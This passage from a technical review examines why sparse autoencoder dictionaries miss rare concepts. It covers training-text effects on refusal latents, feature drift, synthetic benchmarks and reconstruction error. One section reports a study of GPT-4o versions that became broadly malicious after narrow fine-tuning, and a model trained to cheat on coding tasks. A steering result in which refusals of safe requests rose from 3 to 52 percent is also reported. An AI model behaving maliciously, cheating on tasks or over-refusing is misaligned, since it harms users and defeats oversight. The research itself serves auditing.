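The same product, the concept's frequency in the dictionary's training text times the number of live latents, helps interpret an empty search. If it is far below 1, the search would probably have come up empty whether or not the model represents the concept, so the result is weak evidence about the model. Rarity is a poor explanation for the missing latent if the product is far above 1. For a concept that appears once in 100,000 tokens, the product is 0.16 in a dictionary with 16,000 live latents and 10 in one with a million.

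Estimating the frequency is the hard part for concepts such as deception, because no single word marks them. A searcher could label a random sample of the training text by hand or with a language model, but rare concepts need large samples. Finding no instances in a million independently sampled tokens only shows, with about 95 percent confidence, that the concept appears fewer than three times per million tokens. With 12 million live latents, a concept at that limit would score 36, so this result can't establish that the concept was too rare to have a feature.

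The threshold also comes from one model, one type of autoencoder and concrete nouns. Templeton and colleagues suggest that the threshold may be related to Zipf's law, by which the nth most common item is about 1/n as frequent as the most common one. If a dictionary gave one latent to each of the N most common concepts, the rarest of them would have a frequency proportional to 1/N. The threshold would be close to 1/N itself only if the most common concept were present on almost every token. Other kinds of text or concept could easily have a different threshold, and applying this one to dictionaries with only thousands of latents goes well beyond the range the study tested.

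Templeton and colleagues add two caveats. The first is that their dictionaries' training text closely resembled the text that trained Claude 3 Sonnet, so a concept that was rare in one was probably rare in the other, and the effects of the two frequencies can't be separated. In the formula for the saving, p depends on the dictionary's text, while a depends on how strongly the model represents the concept, which may depend on how often the model saw it. A missing latent for a rare element could reflect a low p, a low a, or both. One way to separate them is to train a dictionary on text that contains far more of the concept than usual, which raises p without changing the model.

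The other caveat is that several latents can represent a concept together. A latent for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State would be enough to identify New York City. This also reduces the benefit of learning a dedicated latent. Suppose existing latents already reconstruct most of the strong, rare concept in the table, so that the remainder has strength 3 rather than the full 10. A new latent for the remainder would save about 6 per million tokens instead of 90. A concept closely related to others in the dictionary may therefore lack its own latent at frequencies where an isolated concept would get one.

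### Where extra latents go

If the threshold falls as the number of live latents rises, a wide enough dictionary should have a latent for any concept that the model represents as a direction. But extra latents can also go to concepts that already have one. The smallest Claude dictionary had one San Francisco latent, which became two in the middle dictionary and eleven in the largest. The two larger dictionaries also had a group of earthquake latents with no nearby counterpart in the smallest, so some of the extra latents did go to new concepts.

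*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) describes a way to test what the latents in a larger dictionary contribute, by moving them into a smaller one. Some carried information that the smaller dictionary had missed. Others represented much the same features as the existing latents, but with fewer latents active at a time. According to research cited in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), only a third of the latents in a dictionary of double the width represent new concepts. At that rate, going from 10,000 latents to 20,000 would add about 6,700 concepts, which is a useful gain but smaller than the 10,000 latents added.

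The sparsity penalty affects how much of the dictionary's width is used for splitting features. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports a test on small networks with 64 hidden neurons, trained on a task that limits how many meaningful features they can have. With a penalty of 0.1 or more, the number of features in the dictionary leveled off as its width grew. With a penalty of 0.01, the number kept rising at every width tested, which the paper attributes to splitting. A penalty of 10 suppressed the features entirely, as the formula for the saving predicts when λ/2 exceeds every feature's strength. Dorrell's work also finds that splitting continues as the width grows.

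Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, ask how bad this could get. They treat training as the division of a fixed budget. If feature i is present on a share pᵢ of tokens and gets nᵢ latents, the best dictionary minimizes

p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + …

where Lᵢ(n) is the average loss that remains on feature i when it has n latents, and the numbers of latents add up to the dictionary's width. When each feature is simply present or absent, its first latent does all the good and a second one adds nothing. The best use of N latents is then to give one to each of the N most common features, and every additional latent goes to the next most common one. In this case, more width does solve the problem.

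A larger dictionary may still have no latent for a rare feature if a common feature is a manifold, meaning that its instances form a continuous shape in several dimensions, like the circle of weekdays mentioned earlier. Michaud and colleagues trained autoencoders on points from a circle and found that the loss kept falling slightly as more latents divided the circle into shorter arcs. Dozens of latents could be added before the loss stopped falling. If the circle is common enough, another latent for it can reduce the loss more than a latent for a rare feature would.

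Their model describes this with two exponents, α and β. The frequency of the ith most common feature falls as i^−(1+α), and the loss remaining on a feature with n latents falls as n^−β. The number of features with at least one latent grows in proportion to the dictionary's width if β is larger than α, but only as the width to the power (1+β)/(1+α) if β is smaller. If α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary ten times as wide would cover only about five times as many features.

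A single manifold can take up most of a dictionary. In one simulation, only the most common feature was a manifold, and all the others were either present or absent. When β was much smaller than α, a dictionary of 100 million latents covered only 3 million features, so about 97 million latents went to the manifold.

Michaud and colleagues do not know whether real dictionaries behave this way, and their experiments give reasons for doubt. The shapes that caused the problem were hollow, with every point at the same distance from the center. When the distance also varied, as it would if a model represented some instances of a feature more strongly than others, adding latents to a manifold stopped helping after about two per dimension. They also checked Gemma Scope dictionaries for crowding. Latents crowded onto a small manifold should have nearly identical vectors, but few latents had such a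 close neighbor, and in the one dictionary they examined further, those neighbors were dead.

Their estimate of α is less helpful. In two of these dictionaries, how often a latent was active fell with its rank, with exponents of 0.57 and 0.74, from which they suggest an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. But the exponent in their formula is 1 + α, so these measurements would make α negative and put both dictionaries in the harmless case. They also warn that latents may not correspond one-to-one with features, so the estimate is weak evidence either way.

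### Tests with known features

Nobody has a complete list of the features that a dictionary for a real model should contain, so researchers also test autoencoders on artificial activations built from features they chose. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates activations of 768 numbers from 16,384 features, each of which is a direction by construction. The features' base frequencies range from 0.05 to 40 percent of samples. Many features form hierarchies, just as a golden retriever is always a dog.

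The benchmark has 16,384 features, but its developers recommend dictionaries of 4,096 latents, on the grounds that dictionaries for language models are also narrower than the true number of features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, assumes that such a dictionary learns roughly the 4,096 most common features. Under that assumption, the other 12,288 features, three quarters of the total, have no latent of their own. Yet even a feature at the benchmark's lowest base frequency would appear about 100,000 times in the 200 million training samples.

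The threshold from Claude 3 Sonnet would be misleading here. It would be 1/4,096, or about 0.024 percent, and even the lowest base frequency is twice that. Most features should then have a good chance of getting a latent, yet there are only enough latents for a quarter of them. The threshold reflects how concept frequencies are distributed in text, so it can fail when the distribution is different.

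The autoencoders recovered even the common features imperfectly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso matched each latent to the feature with the most similar direction and measured how well the latent's activity predicted that feature. The best average F1 score was about 0.88, while linear probes averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. Matryoshka autoencoders did best. They train nested dictionaries so that the first few latents must reconstruct the activation on their own. Another design reconstructed the activations better but matched the true features less well, so a low reconstruction error does not show that a dictionary has found the right features.

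Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute part of the problem to the shortage of latents, which leads the autoencoder to blend several features into one latent. A rare concept can therefore contribute to a latent whose label names something more common. Their results also weaken a common defense of sparse autoencoders, that a dictionary may perform poorly on a language model because the model's features are not directions. In this benchmark every feature is a direction, and the problem still occurs.

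In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 features and trained dictionaries with 3,200 latents, one for every feature. The feature frequencies were long-tailed, ranging from about 6 percent of samples to about 3 in a million. Four kinds of autoencoder reached an explained variance of about 71 percent, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, while TopK recovered 43 percent. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

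Rarity cannot be the whole explanation, because the same three designs recovered almost nothing even when all the features were equally common. One of them found 3 of the 3,200. TopK found 99.9 percent in that setting, so its fall to 43 percent does seem to be an effect of unequal frequencies. The test is also severe, with 32 features per dimension and random directions that overlap a good deal. It shows that an autoencoder with enough latents can still miss rare features, but its percentages are not estimates for language models.

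### Better recovery of rare features

Some of these losses come from how standard autoencoders are trained, and two studies from October 2026 recover more by changing it. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) replace the encoder, which computes all the feature activities in one step, with a search for the best sparse combination of features for each activation. They tested this on 16 artificial settings, with 3,072 to 12,288 features in 768 dimensions and feature frequencies ranging from equal to strongly long-tailed.

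Standard autoencoders did well with few features and fairly equal frequencies, but much worse as the number of features grew and the frequencies became more unequal. Even with equal frequencies, the average similarity between the TopK dictionary's vectors and the true directions fell from 0.98 with 3,072 features to 0.18 with 12,288. The new method recovered the features almost perfectly in all 16 settings, so the activations contained enough information to find the rare features that the standard autoencoders missed.

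Vafaii and colleagues also compute the activities in repeated steps, and they change how the dictionary learns. Their method, BeFOND, rescales each update to compensate for how rarely a feature is active. They tested it on SynthSAEBench with 16,384 latents, one per feature. On the rarest quarter of the features, BeFOND scored higher than any other method they tried. Its F1 on that quarter was 0.28 after 1,000 updates, higher than either of two versions with ordinary gradient learning reached after 100,000. An F1 of 0.28 is still low, but the comparison suggests that slow learning is a large part of why a dictionary with room for rare features lacks them.

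They then trained dictionaries on Gemma 2 2B with widths from about 16,000 to 524,000, and measured how well the best single latent could classify text on 113 tasks. For two standard designs, making the dictionary 32 times as wide improved accuracy by only about 0.6 percentage points. BeFOND improved by 1.8 points, from 77.1 to 78.9 percent. These averages do not isolate rare concepts, so they cannot show how many rare concepts BeFOND gained. Training also used only 50 million tokens, so a concept that appears once in a million tokens would come up about 50 times.

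## Chat text, pretraining text and the latents each produces

Whoever trains a dictionary chooses both the text, which affects how often a concept comes up, and the model that processes it. The two choices are easy to confuse because "a dictionary for a chat model" could describe either. Many language models have a base version, trained only on general text such as web pages and books, and a chat version, which is the base model after further training as an assistant. Either version can process web pages or transcripts of conversations, so a dictionary for a chat model may have been trained on text that included no conversations.

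If a concept never occurs in the autoencoder's training text, a latent for it does not reduce the training loss, even if the model would represent the concept strongly in other text.

### A withheld class of images

The cleanest way to test the effect of training data is to remove one concept and change nothing else. Zhang and colleagues ran the ten classes of Imagenette, a small public image collection, through the vision model DINOv3, which turns each picture into 768 numbers. They trained some dictionaries on the results for all ten classes and others with the tench (a freshwater fish) left out. The vision model stayed the same. Tench was the easiest of the ten classes for a linear classifier to separate from the rest.

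With tench in the training data, a single latent in a TopK dictionary detected it with an F1 of 0.98. Without tench, the best score was 0.80, from a combination of latents that detects a picture when all of them are active. In ReLU dictionaries, leaving out tench lowered the score from 0.87 to 0.74. At 0.74, 94 percent of the pictures that the combination picked out were tench, but it found only 61 percent of the tench. Detection of the other nine classes hardly changed.

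The vision model distinguishes tench better than anything else in the collection. But someone who had only the second kind of dictionary could search it for a tench latent, find none, and conclude that the model doesn't distinguish tench at all.

The score of 0.80 also shows that latents learned from other classes can partly substitute for a missing one. However, the researchers needed labeled pictures of tench to choose the combination, so this method tests for known concepts rather than discovering unknown ones. The score might also be lower for a concept that is harder to separate than tench.

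### The refusal direction in two dictionaries

The best-known test on a language model uses the refusal direction, a single direction that turns refusal on or off in several open chat models. Researchers compute this direction, r, as the model's mean activation on harmful requests minus its mean activation on harmless ones, usually at the last token before the reply. Because they compute r from the activations alone, without using a dictionary, they already know that the activations vary along r and can check how well a dictionary represents it.

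Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, computed r from 64 pairs of requests at the middle layer of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, which has half a billion parameters. They trained two ReLU dictionaries on that layer with identical settings, using 32,768 latents and 400 million tokens for each. One was trained on the Pile, a large collection of general text, and the other on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations between people and chatbots. Chat models mark the start and end of each turn with special tokens, so the researchers wrapped every Pile passage in the markers for a user's turn.

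By the usual averages, each dictionary did somewhat better on its own kind of text:

| Measure | Chat-text dictionary | Pile dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance on chats | 81% | 75% |
| Active latents per token on chats | 57 | 75 |
| Explained variance on the Pile | 74% | 81% |
| Active latents per token on the Pile | 71 | 63 |

The difference was much larger for the refusal direction. Kissane and colleagues ranked each dictionary's latents by how much their average activity differed between harmful and harmless requests. They then found the weighted sum of the top k latents' vectors that came closest to r. It took more than 32 latents from the Pile dictionary to get closer to r than one latent from the chat-text dictionary.

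An average over all tokens can hide such a difference, because the refusal direction concerns a single position in each request. Suppose that one token in 10,000 comes at the end of a harmful request, and that activations there vary about as much as elsewhere. A dictionary that failed completely to reconstruct those activations would lose only about 0.01 percentage points of explained variance. The 6-point gap in the table must then come almost entirely from other tokens, and a gap of zero would not have shown that the Pile dictionary had a refusal latent.

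In the chat-text dictionary, the top two latents were active on the markers at the end of a harmful request, just before a refusal, and the third was active at the end of harmless requests. All three are easy to relate to r. In the Pile dictionary, the top latent was active on turn markers, often at the end of the assistant's reply, and the second was active on line breaks, often in text about chemistry.

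The Pile latent whose direction was closest to r was different from the others. It was active on words like "bomb" and "terrorists", and the researchers describe it as a coarser latent for references to harm. Someone searching for a refusal latent could easily settle on this one unless they checked whether it also responds when people merely mention harm.

Kissane and colleagues suggest that frequency explains the difference. Text about harmful things is common in the Pile, but harmful instructions are much rarer, so a latent for harmful things reduces the loss more than one for harmful instructions. Their chat-text latent also affected the model's refusals more than the Pile latent did.

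### The text mattered more than the model

To compare the effects of the model and the training text, the researchers trained two more dictionaries on the base version of the same model, one on each kind of text. The target was still the chat model's refusal direction, r. The dictionary trained on the base model and chat text reconstructed r better than the one trained on the chat model and the Pile, and it had a latent closer to r than any in the other dictionary. For this concept, using chat text mattered more than using the chat model.

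This fits earlier work by the same group, which kept the text fixed and changed the model. Dictionaries trained on a base model usually transferred well to the chat version there. Even a dictionary trained only on the users' side of the conversations, about 100 million tokens, reconstructed the refusal direction better than the one trained on 400 million tokens of the Pile.

The base model succeeded even though nobody had trained it to refuse as an assistant. This is plausible because r comes from comparing two kinds of request, before any reply, and the best latents are active where a harmful request ends. A base model can represent that a request is harmful without declining it, so finding such a latent doesn't show that a model refuses.

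Kissane and colleagues present these results as preliminary. They used one small model and one type of autoencoder, trained only one dictionary on each combination of model and text, and did not vary the sparsity or the random seed. They cite a report by McGrath that a dictionary for Llama 3 8B, a model 16 times as large, also worked best for chat applications when it was trained on chats. In McGrath's report, though, using the base model instead of the chat model also made the dictionary less useful, so the choice of model may matter more than it did for refusal in Qwen.

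### One run for each kind of text

With a single run per text, some of the difference could be luck, since a change of random seed alone already replaces many latents.

*SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching*, a forum post, gives an idea of how the two effects compare. The author trained 73 dictionaries on GPT-2 small, an early language model, and counted a latent as matched if the other dictionary had one with a sufficiently similar vector. These are the results for dictionaries with 12,288 latents:

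| What differed between the two dictionaries | Share of latents with a match |
|---|---|
| Only the random seed | 55–56% |
| The Pile and RedPajama (both general text) | 29% |
| OpenWebText and RedPajama (both general text) | 24% |
| OpenWebText and TinyStories (web pages and synthetic stories) | 15% |
| The Pile and TinyStories | 11% |
| RedPajama and TinyStories | 6% |

Changing the text replaced many more latents than changing the seed, even though both texts were broad collections drawn largely from the web. The absolute numbers come from one small model and are probably too high, since several latents could share the same match. The post also did not test chat text. But the larger effect of changing the text makes it less likely that the Qwen result was only an accident of the seed.

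The amount of training text also affects which latents a dictionary learns. Ghosh and Mathai (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries on between 5 million and 500 million tokens and compared their latents one to one with those of the 500-million-token runs. For one type of dictionary on Gemma 2 2B, the share that matched under a strict test rose from 2 percent with 5 million tokens to 29 percent with 50 million. Reconstruction often came close to its final quality with much less text than the latents needed to match those of the longest runs. Two dictionaries trained on text from the same source can therefore have similar explained variance but very different latents, so a latent missing from one short run is weak evidence about the source text and even weaker evidence about the model.

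None of this measures how often a run on the Pile would produce a refusal latent. Measuring that would take several runs on each text with different seeds, all searched the same way.

### Refusal in Gemma

In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) later found a similar but smaller effect in Gemma 2 2B, a model about four times as large as the one in the Qwen study. They started with the public Gemma Scope dictionaries, which had been trained using the base model and pretraining text. They took the dictionaries for five layers, trained them further on LMSYS chats, and compared them with the originals. They reconstructed the refusal direction by running the activations for harmful and harmless requests through a dictionary and taking the difference between the average reconstructions.

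The original dictionaries reconstructed the direction with a cosine similarity of 0.86, and the ones with extra training on chats reached 0.98. Yeo and colleagues call this slightly higher fidelity, but the difference matters more than it appears to from the cosines. The first reconstruction is about 31 degrees from the true direction, and the second is about 11 degrees from it. Even after the best possible rescaling, the first misses 26 percent of the direction's squared length (1 − 0.86²), while the second misses 4 percent.

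Again, a general measure barely revealed the problem. The researchers replaced the model's activations with the dictionaries' reconstructions and measured how well the model still predicted text. On harmful requests, the original dictionaries did about as well as the others. On the model's own replies, the chat versions did better, with a loss of about 0.33 compared with 0.42 to 0.48. The unaltered model's loss was 0.30.

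The cosine of 0.86 describes the reconstruction as a whole, with every latent contributing, so someone searching an ordinary dictionary can't infer from it that any one latent represents refusal. Krzyzanowski began the Qwen project after finding that the refusal direction in a Gemma Scope dictionary was spread over many latents.

Yeo and colleagues instead found a group of latents, 7 in Gemma and 10 in Llama 3.1 8B, that were relevant to refusal in all seven categories of harmful request. Changing the activity of these latents affected refusals more than changing latents specific to one category. Several had labels about caution or the need for approval, and one in Llama had a label about advertising and promotional content. A text search for "refusal" would miss latents with labels like these.

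These latents were most active on the special tokens that mark the end of the user's turn, and their activity fell sharply when the researchers left those tokens out. Ordinary pretraining text contains few if any such tokens. Anyone searching for a chat concept should therefore put the examples in the chat model's exact format and include the markers among the tokens they check.

### Feature drift

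When the latents of a base-model dictionary are also useful for a chat model, part of the reason may be that the two models have nearly the same activations. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) argues that this explanation is incomplete, because training a model as an assistant mostly recombines concepts that it already had. On this account, the directions stay useful, but the model starts using them in different situations and to different degrees.

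They trained TopK dictionaries with 65,536 latents on base models from three families (Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5), using 2 billion tokens of pretraining text. Switching the base model's input from pretraining text to chats raised unexplained variance by about 5 percent, and then switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2 to 3 percent. The text again mattered more than the model, this time in larger models and with a different type of encoder.

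The argument for drift comes from the 13 to 17 percent of tokens on which the two versions of a model had clearly different activations (cosine similarity below 0.9). On these tokens, the dictionary's squared error on the chat model's activation was only 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the two models' activations, so the dictionary was capturing some of what had changed. It did so with different latents, since only 10 to 50 percent of the latents active for either model on such a token were active for both.

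Galichin and colleagues then looked at refusal in Gemma 2 2B. They found the 64 latents whose activity rose most on harmful requests compared with harmless ones, first in the chat model and then in the base model. Only 5 latents were on both lists. They also measured how closely a weighted sum of the top latents could match the refusal direction:

| Latents used | Chosen from the chat model (cosine) | Chosen from the base model (cosine) |
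|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| 32 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| 64 | 0.51 | 0.34 |

The top latent had a cosine of only 0.10 with the refusal direction, so anyone testing it as a candidate for refusal would reject it. The 64 latents chosen from the chat model together could still strongly influence refusals, while those chosen from the base model had much less effect. The dictionary evidently contained something relevant to refusal, but no obvious latent for it.

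The cosine of 0.51 is compatible with the 0.86 from Yeo and colleagues, who used a different dictionary and let all its latents contribute. Galichin and colleagues allowed only 64 latents, all of which had to be more active on harmful requests and have positive weights. Requiring more activity on harmful requests may have lowered the cosine, since one of the three most important latents in the Qwen study was more active on harmless ones.

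Feature drift plausibly explains why base-model dictionaries transfer, but the refusal result doesn't rule out that assistant training creates new directions. A cosine of 0.51 leaves 74 percent of the refusal direction's squared length unexplained, and some of that could be new. Galichin and colleagues cite work in which researchers trained a single dictionary on the base and chat versions of a model and found concepts specific to the chat version, such as apologies and tool use.

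A label based on pretraining text describes when a latent was active in the base model, and the chat model may use the same latent for something else. If this drift is common, searchers should run their examples through the chat model, even when the dictionary comes from the base model. In Gemma, a searcher who used the base model would have missed 59 of the 64 latents that changed most in the chat model.

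### Persona latents from pretraining text

A dictionary trained on pretraining text may still be useful for studying how assistants misbehave, despite the results so far. The main evidence is an OpenAI study, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). It examined versions of GPT-4o that, after further training on bad advice in one narrow area, such as car maintenance, also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions.

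Their dictionary had 2.1 million latents and was trained on activations from the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model, using about 136 billion tokens of pretraining text. They chose this text because they expected the representations behind such broad changes to form during pretraining. They applied the dictionary to the chat model before and after the training on bad advice, and ranked the latents by how much their average activity increased on 44 test prompts. From the top 1,000, they selected the 10 that most strongly influenced the malicious answers.

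The strongest latent, called "toxic persona", is most active in pretraining text on quotes from morally questionable characters. Several other latents concern sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice and sarcastic characters in fiction. In the main set of models compared, the change in the toxic persona latent's activity perfectly separated the models that had become misaligned from the rest. Its activity also rose in a model trained to cheat on coding tasks, although that model gave no malicious answers in the main test.

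So pretraining text can produce latents that matter for an assistant's behavior. But the researchers found these latents by checking which ones had changed most and then working out what each represented, not by searching for a concept chosen in advance. Someone searching the labels for "malicious assistant" might have missed latents described in terms of dysfunctional relationships or satire.

Wang and colleagues call their study a relatively straightforward audit. They already knew about the bad behavior, could produce it easily and had a set of prompts that brought it out. The extra training was brief and narrow, so the misaligned latents were likely to be among those that changed most. They suggest that longer training might require other tools.

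### Width, model size or concept

The studies differ in too many ways to say firmly why OpenAI's dictionary contained useful latents for misalignment when the Pile dictionary lacked a clear one for refusal. OpenAI's dictionary had 64 times as many latents and was trained on 340 times as much text, and the model was far larger. The researchers also looked for different things.

Using a wider dictionary probably helps, because wider dictionaries have latents for rarer concepts, as the threshold in Claude 3 Sonnet showed. Kissane and colleagues proposed testing whether a wider Pile dictionary would solve their problem, but had not run the test. Width can't help with a concept that never occurs in the text, and more text of the same kind may not help much either if it contains almost no requests to an assistant.

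A dictionary can have a latent with a strong effect on refusal even if it is not very wide and its training text includes no chats. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) used educational web pages to train dictionaries for chat versions of Qwen3. The dictionaries for Qwen3 4B had only about 16,000 latents. They took a single written refusal, kept the latents that were active on at least five of its tokens, and tested these to find the most effective one. On XSTest, a refusal benchmark, increasing that latent raised the share of unsafe requests the model refused from 69 to 95 percent, and the share of safe requests it refused from 3 to 52 percent.

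This doesn't directly contradict the Qwen 1.5 study, because the two studies used "refusal" for different things. He and colleagues looked for latents active during the reply, on phrases such as "I'm sorry, but I cannot". Apologies and statements of inability are common on web pages. The Qwen 1.5 study took its refusal direction from the end of the request, before any reply, where the model has to represent that someone has asked an assistant for something harmful. He and colleagues did not measure how often their latent is active outside refusals, so it may not be dedicated to refusal.

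Model size is the hardest factor to assess. Galichin and colleagues tested two sizes in each family, from 2 to 9 billion parameters. Changing the text and the model made their dictionaries for both sizes of Qwen2.5 only very slightly worse, but it hurt those for Gemma and Llama more. So in this range, the model family made a clear difference that size doesn't explain.

They attribute it to the large amount of conversation in Qwen's pretraining text, which would make the base and chat models more alike. That explains why changing the model barely worsened reconstruction. It is less clear why changing the text also had little effect, since the dictionary's training text was the same web-based collection for every family. These results are also measures of reconstruction, and the two dictionaries for Qwen 1.5 showed that such measures reveal little about a particular latent.

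The kind of concept seems to explain the most. Villains' speech and sarcasm are common in web pages and fiction, and the persona latents often respond to properties of long passages, so they can reduce the loss on many tokens. The end of a harmful request to an assistant is a single position in a kind of text that general collections rarely contain. Before looking at any dictionary, a searcher can ask whether the concept would turn up in ordinary books and web pages or only in conversations with an assistant. The second kind includes refusing, correcting a user and deciding whether to call a tool, at least as an assistant does them.

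Nobody has yet tested this explanation by varying one factor at a time. To test it directly, researchers would train dictionaries for the same model on each kind of text, using several widths and seeds, and search them for both kinds of concept.

### What public dictionaries were trained on

The name of a public dictionary often says which model it is for and nothing about the text. These are the choices behind three current collections:

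| Collection | Model that supplied the activations | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope 2, base versions | Gemma 3 base models | Text from the same distribution as Gemma 3's pretraining text |
| Gemma Scope 2, chat versions | Gemma 3 chat models, starting from the base dictionaries | Chats: users' prompts from OpenAssistant and LMSYS, with the Gemma models' own replies |
| *Qwen-Scope* | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 base models | Qwen's unpublished pretraining text |
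| Qwen3-Instruct SAE (June 2026) | Qwen3 chat models | FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages |

The details for Gemma come from McDougall and colleagues, and those for both Qwen collections come from He and colleagues, who developed the second one. Their comparison lists the training text for Gemma Scope 2 only as proprietary and doesn't mention that it includes chats. The developer's own description is worth checking when a question depends on the training text.

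Gemma Scope 2 offers the most ways to investigate a missing latent. According to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, every dictionary for a base model has a counterpart that was trained further for the chat model. Searching both shows whether a concept gains a latent when the model and the text both change, but not which change is responsible. For some layers, the collection also includes dictionaries trained with different random seeds at one combination of width and sparsity, so a searcher can check there whether a latent is missing only by chance in one training run.

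The chat versions still have a gap in their coverage, because their prompts come from two collections of fairly ordinary conversations with chatbots. A concept that arises only when a model works for hours as a coding agent, for example, may be as rare in those collections as refusal is in the Pile.

The name "Qwen3-Instruct SAE" is the easiest to misread, because "Instruct" refers to the chat models that supplied the activations, while the text was 5 to 9 billion tokens of web pages. The Pile dictionary that lacked a clear refusal latent also combined a chat model with pretraining text, though it used much less text. He et al. measured reconstruction only on held-out pages from the same collection, so their figures don't show how well the dictionaries work on conversations. The developers had not released the dictionaries when the paper appeared.

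*Qwen-Scope* is harder to judge. If Qwen3's pretraining text contains as many conversations as Galichin and colleagues believe Qwen2.5's did, *Qwen-Scope*'s dictionaries may have latents for chat concepts even though they come from base models. Outsiders can't count how often a concept occurs in unpublished text, but they can run conversations through a dictionary and check for latents dedicated to other things that occur only in chats, such as a user correcting the assistant. If it has several, a lack of chat text is a less likely reason for the missing latent.

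## What the reconstruction leaves out

Some concepts have no latent because the dictionary fails to rebuild the part of the activation that carries them. That part ends up in the reconstruction error.

### Why a good average proves little

As with the refusal direction, an average over all tokens can hide the loss of one concept, and the rarer the concept, the less its loss affects the average. Suppose a concept occurs on one token in a million and accounts for 10 percent of a typical token's variance there. Losing it raises the unexplained variance by one ten-millionth of the total. A dictionary that leaves 20 percent of the variance unexplained could be missing two million such concepts.

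The same problem affects common concepts. Researchers can see this in board games, where they know what a model has to track. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes work by Karvonen and colleagues on models trained on transcripts of chess and Othello games. For chess, linear probes scored 0.98 on properties of the board. Single latents from the best dictionaries scored only 0.48, and combining several precise latents per property raised this to 0.85. Doubling the dictionary width from 4,096 to 8,192 latents improved scores of this kind, even though the usual measures, which don't use knowledge of the board, did not distinguish the two sizes.

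A large reconstruction error on prompts about a concept doesn't necessarily mean that the autoencoder lacks a feature for it. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) finds that inputs unlike the training data often produce a larger error and activate more latents, so the error may be large because the prompts are unusual.

### Olah's "dark matter"

In a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (July 2024), Chris Olah compared the features that dictionaries miss to dark matter. The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had, by Olah's count, about 13 million features, including some for San Francisco neighborhoods. Claude also had information about small coffee shops and street intersections in the city. If each neighborhood has at least a hundred such places, the model should have at least a hundred times as many features as the dictionary. Olah suggested that features too rare to recover might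 be the vast majority, though less important because they seldom come up.

This was a guess about how many features are missing, based on what the model has learned. Later papers often use "dark matter" for the reconstruction error, which is a different quantity. Rare features could outnumber all the others and still make up a small share of the error, because each contributes so little variance.

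### Linear and nonlinear error

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how much of the reconstruction error a simple function of the activation can predict. They used public dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran 300 passages from the Pile through the models and dropped the first 200 tokens of each, which dictionaries reconstruct more easily. They fitted linear regressions on 150,000 of the remaining activations, which numbered about 247,000, and tested on the rest.

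Write e for the error x − x̂. The first regression predicts its squared size from the activation, with a single vector of weights a:

‖e‖² ≈ a·x

The full activation explained 70 to 95 percent of the variance in the size of the reconstruction error, although the fit was worse in the first and last few layers. In most layers, the token's identity, the activation's length and the number of active latents were all much poorer predictors.

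The second regression predicts the error vector itself, using a matrix of weights B (both regressions also include a constant). It divides the error into two parts:

linear error = Bx

nonlinear error = e − Bx

Here the regression explained between 15 and 72 percent of the variance, and less for wider dictionaries and those with more active latents. The linear error had a cosine similarity of about 0.5 with the activation, which suggests that B does more than correct the length of the reconstructions. Gemma Scope's reconstructions are about 10 percent shorter than the activations, and if B only restored that missing length, the linear error would point in the same direction as the activation, with a cosine similarity near 1.

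### Where an absent concept should appear

Engels and colleagues think of the error as a sum of three things:

e = absent features + dense part + introduced error

The absent features are directions that have no latent in the dictionary. The dense part is anything in the activation that is not a sparse sum of directions, such as noise or some nonlinear representations. The introduced error comes from the autoencoder's mistakes with features it has learned, such as giving a latent the wrong activation value.

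An absent feature should appear mostly in the linear error. If its direction u is perpendicular to everything the dictionary has learned, it contributes (u·x)u to the activation, and all of that goes into the error. Since (u·x)u is a linear function of x, the regression can reproduce it exactly. The regression can also reproduce a missing circle of weekdays exactly if the circle lies in a plane of its own, so a curved concept doesn't necessarily produce nonlinear error. The introduced error is not a linear function of x, because it depends on which latents the encoder activates.

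Real directions overlap, so the separation is imperfect. In the worked example with four texts, all the error came from one poorly represented concept, D. The best linear fit to that error explains 87 percent of its variance, and the other 13 percent counts as nonlinear. A missing concept can therefore contribute to both the linear and nonlinear parts of the error.

Engels and colleagues tested the method on activations whose composition they knew. They took a dictionary's reconstructions, which are sparse sums of known vectors, and ran them through the same dictionary again with some latents removed. They added noise to the input to simulate the dense part, and noise to the output to simulate the introduced error. The method's estimates of the two correlated with the amounts of noise at 0.98 and 0.90, respectively. The method didn't work as expected when they built the activations from random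 vectors instead, so its success depends on some structure in the reconstructions that random sums lack.

### Do the two parts differ?

Three experiments compared the linear and nonlinear parts of the error. The first used the fact that when a vector x is a sum of nearly perpendicular features, a linear function of x can predict its squared length. Suppose each feature is either absent or present at a fixed strength sᵢ along a unit direction yᵢ, and let a = s₁y₁ + s₂y₂ + …. If the features are exactly perpendicular, a·x is the sum of sᵢ² over the features present, which equals ‖x‖². Across 329 dictionaries, a linear regression predicted the squared length of the activations almost perfectly and that of the linear error fairly well. It did notably worse on the nonlinear error, which suggests that this part contains fewer unlearned features.

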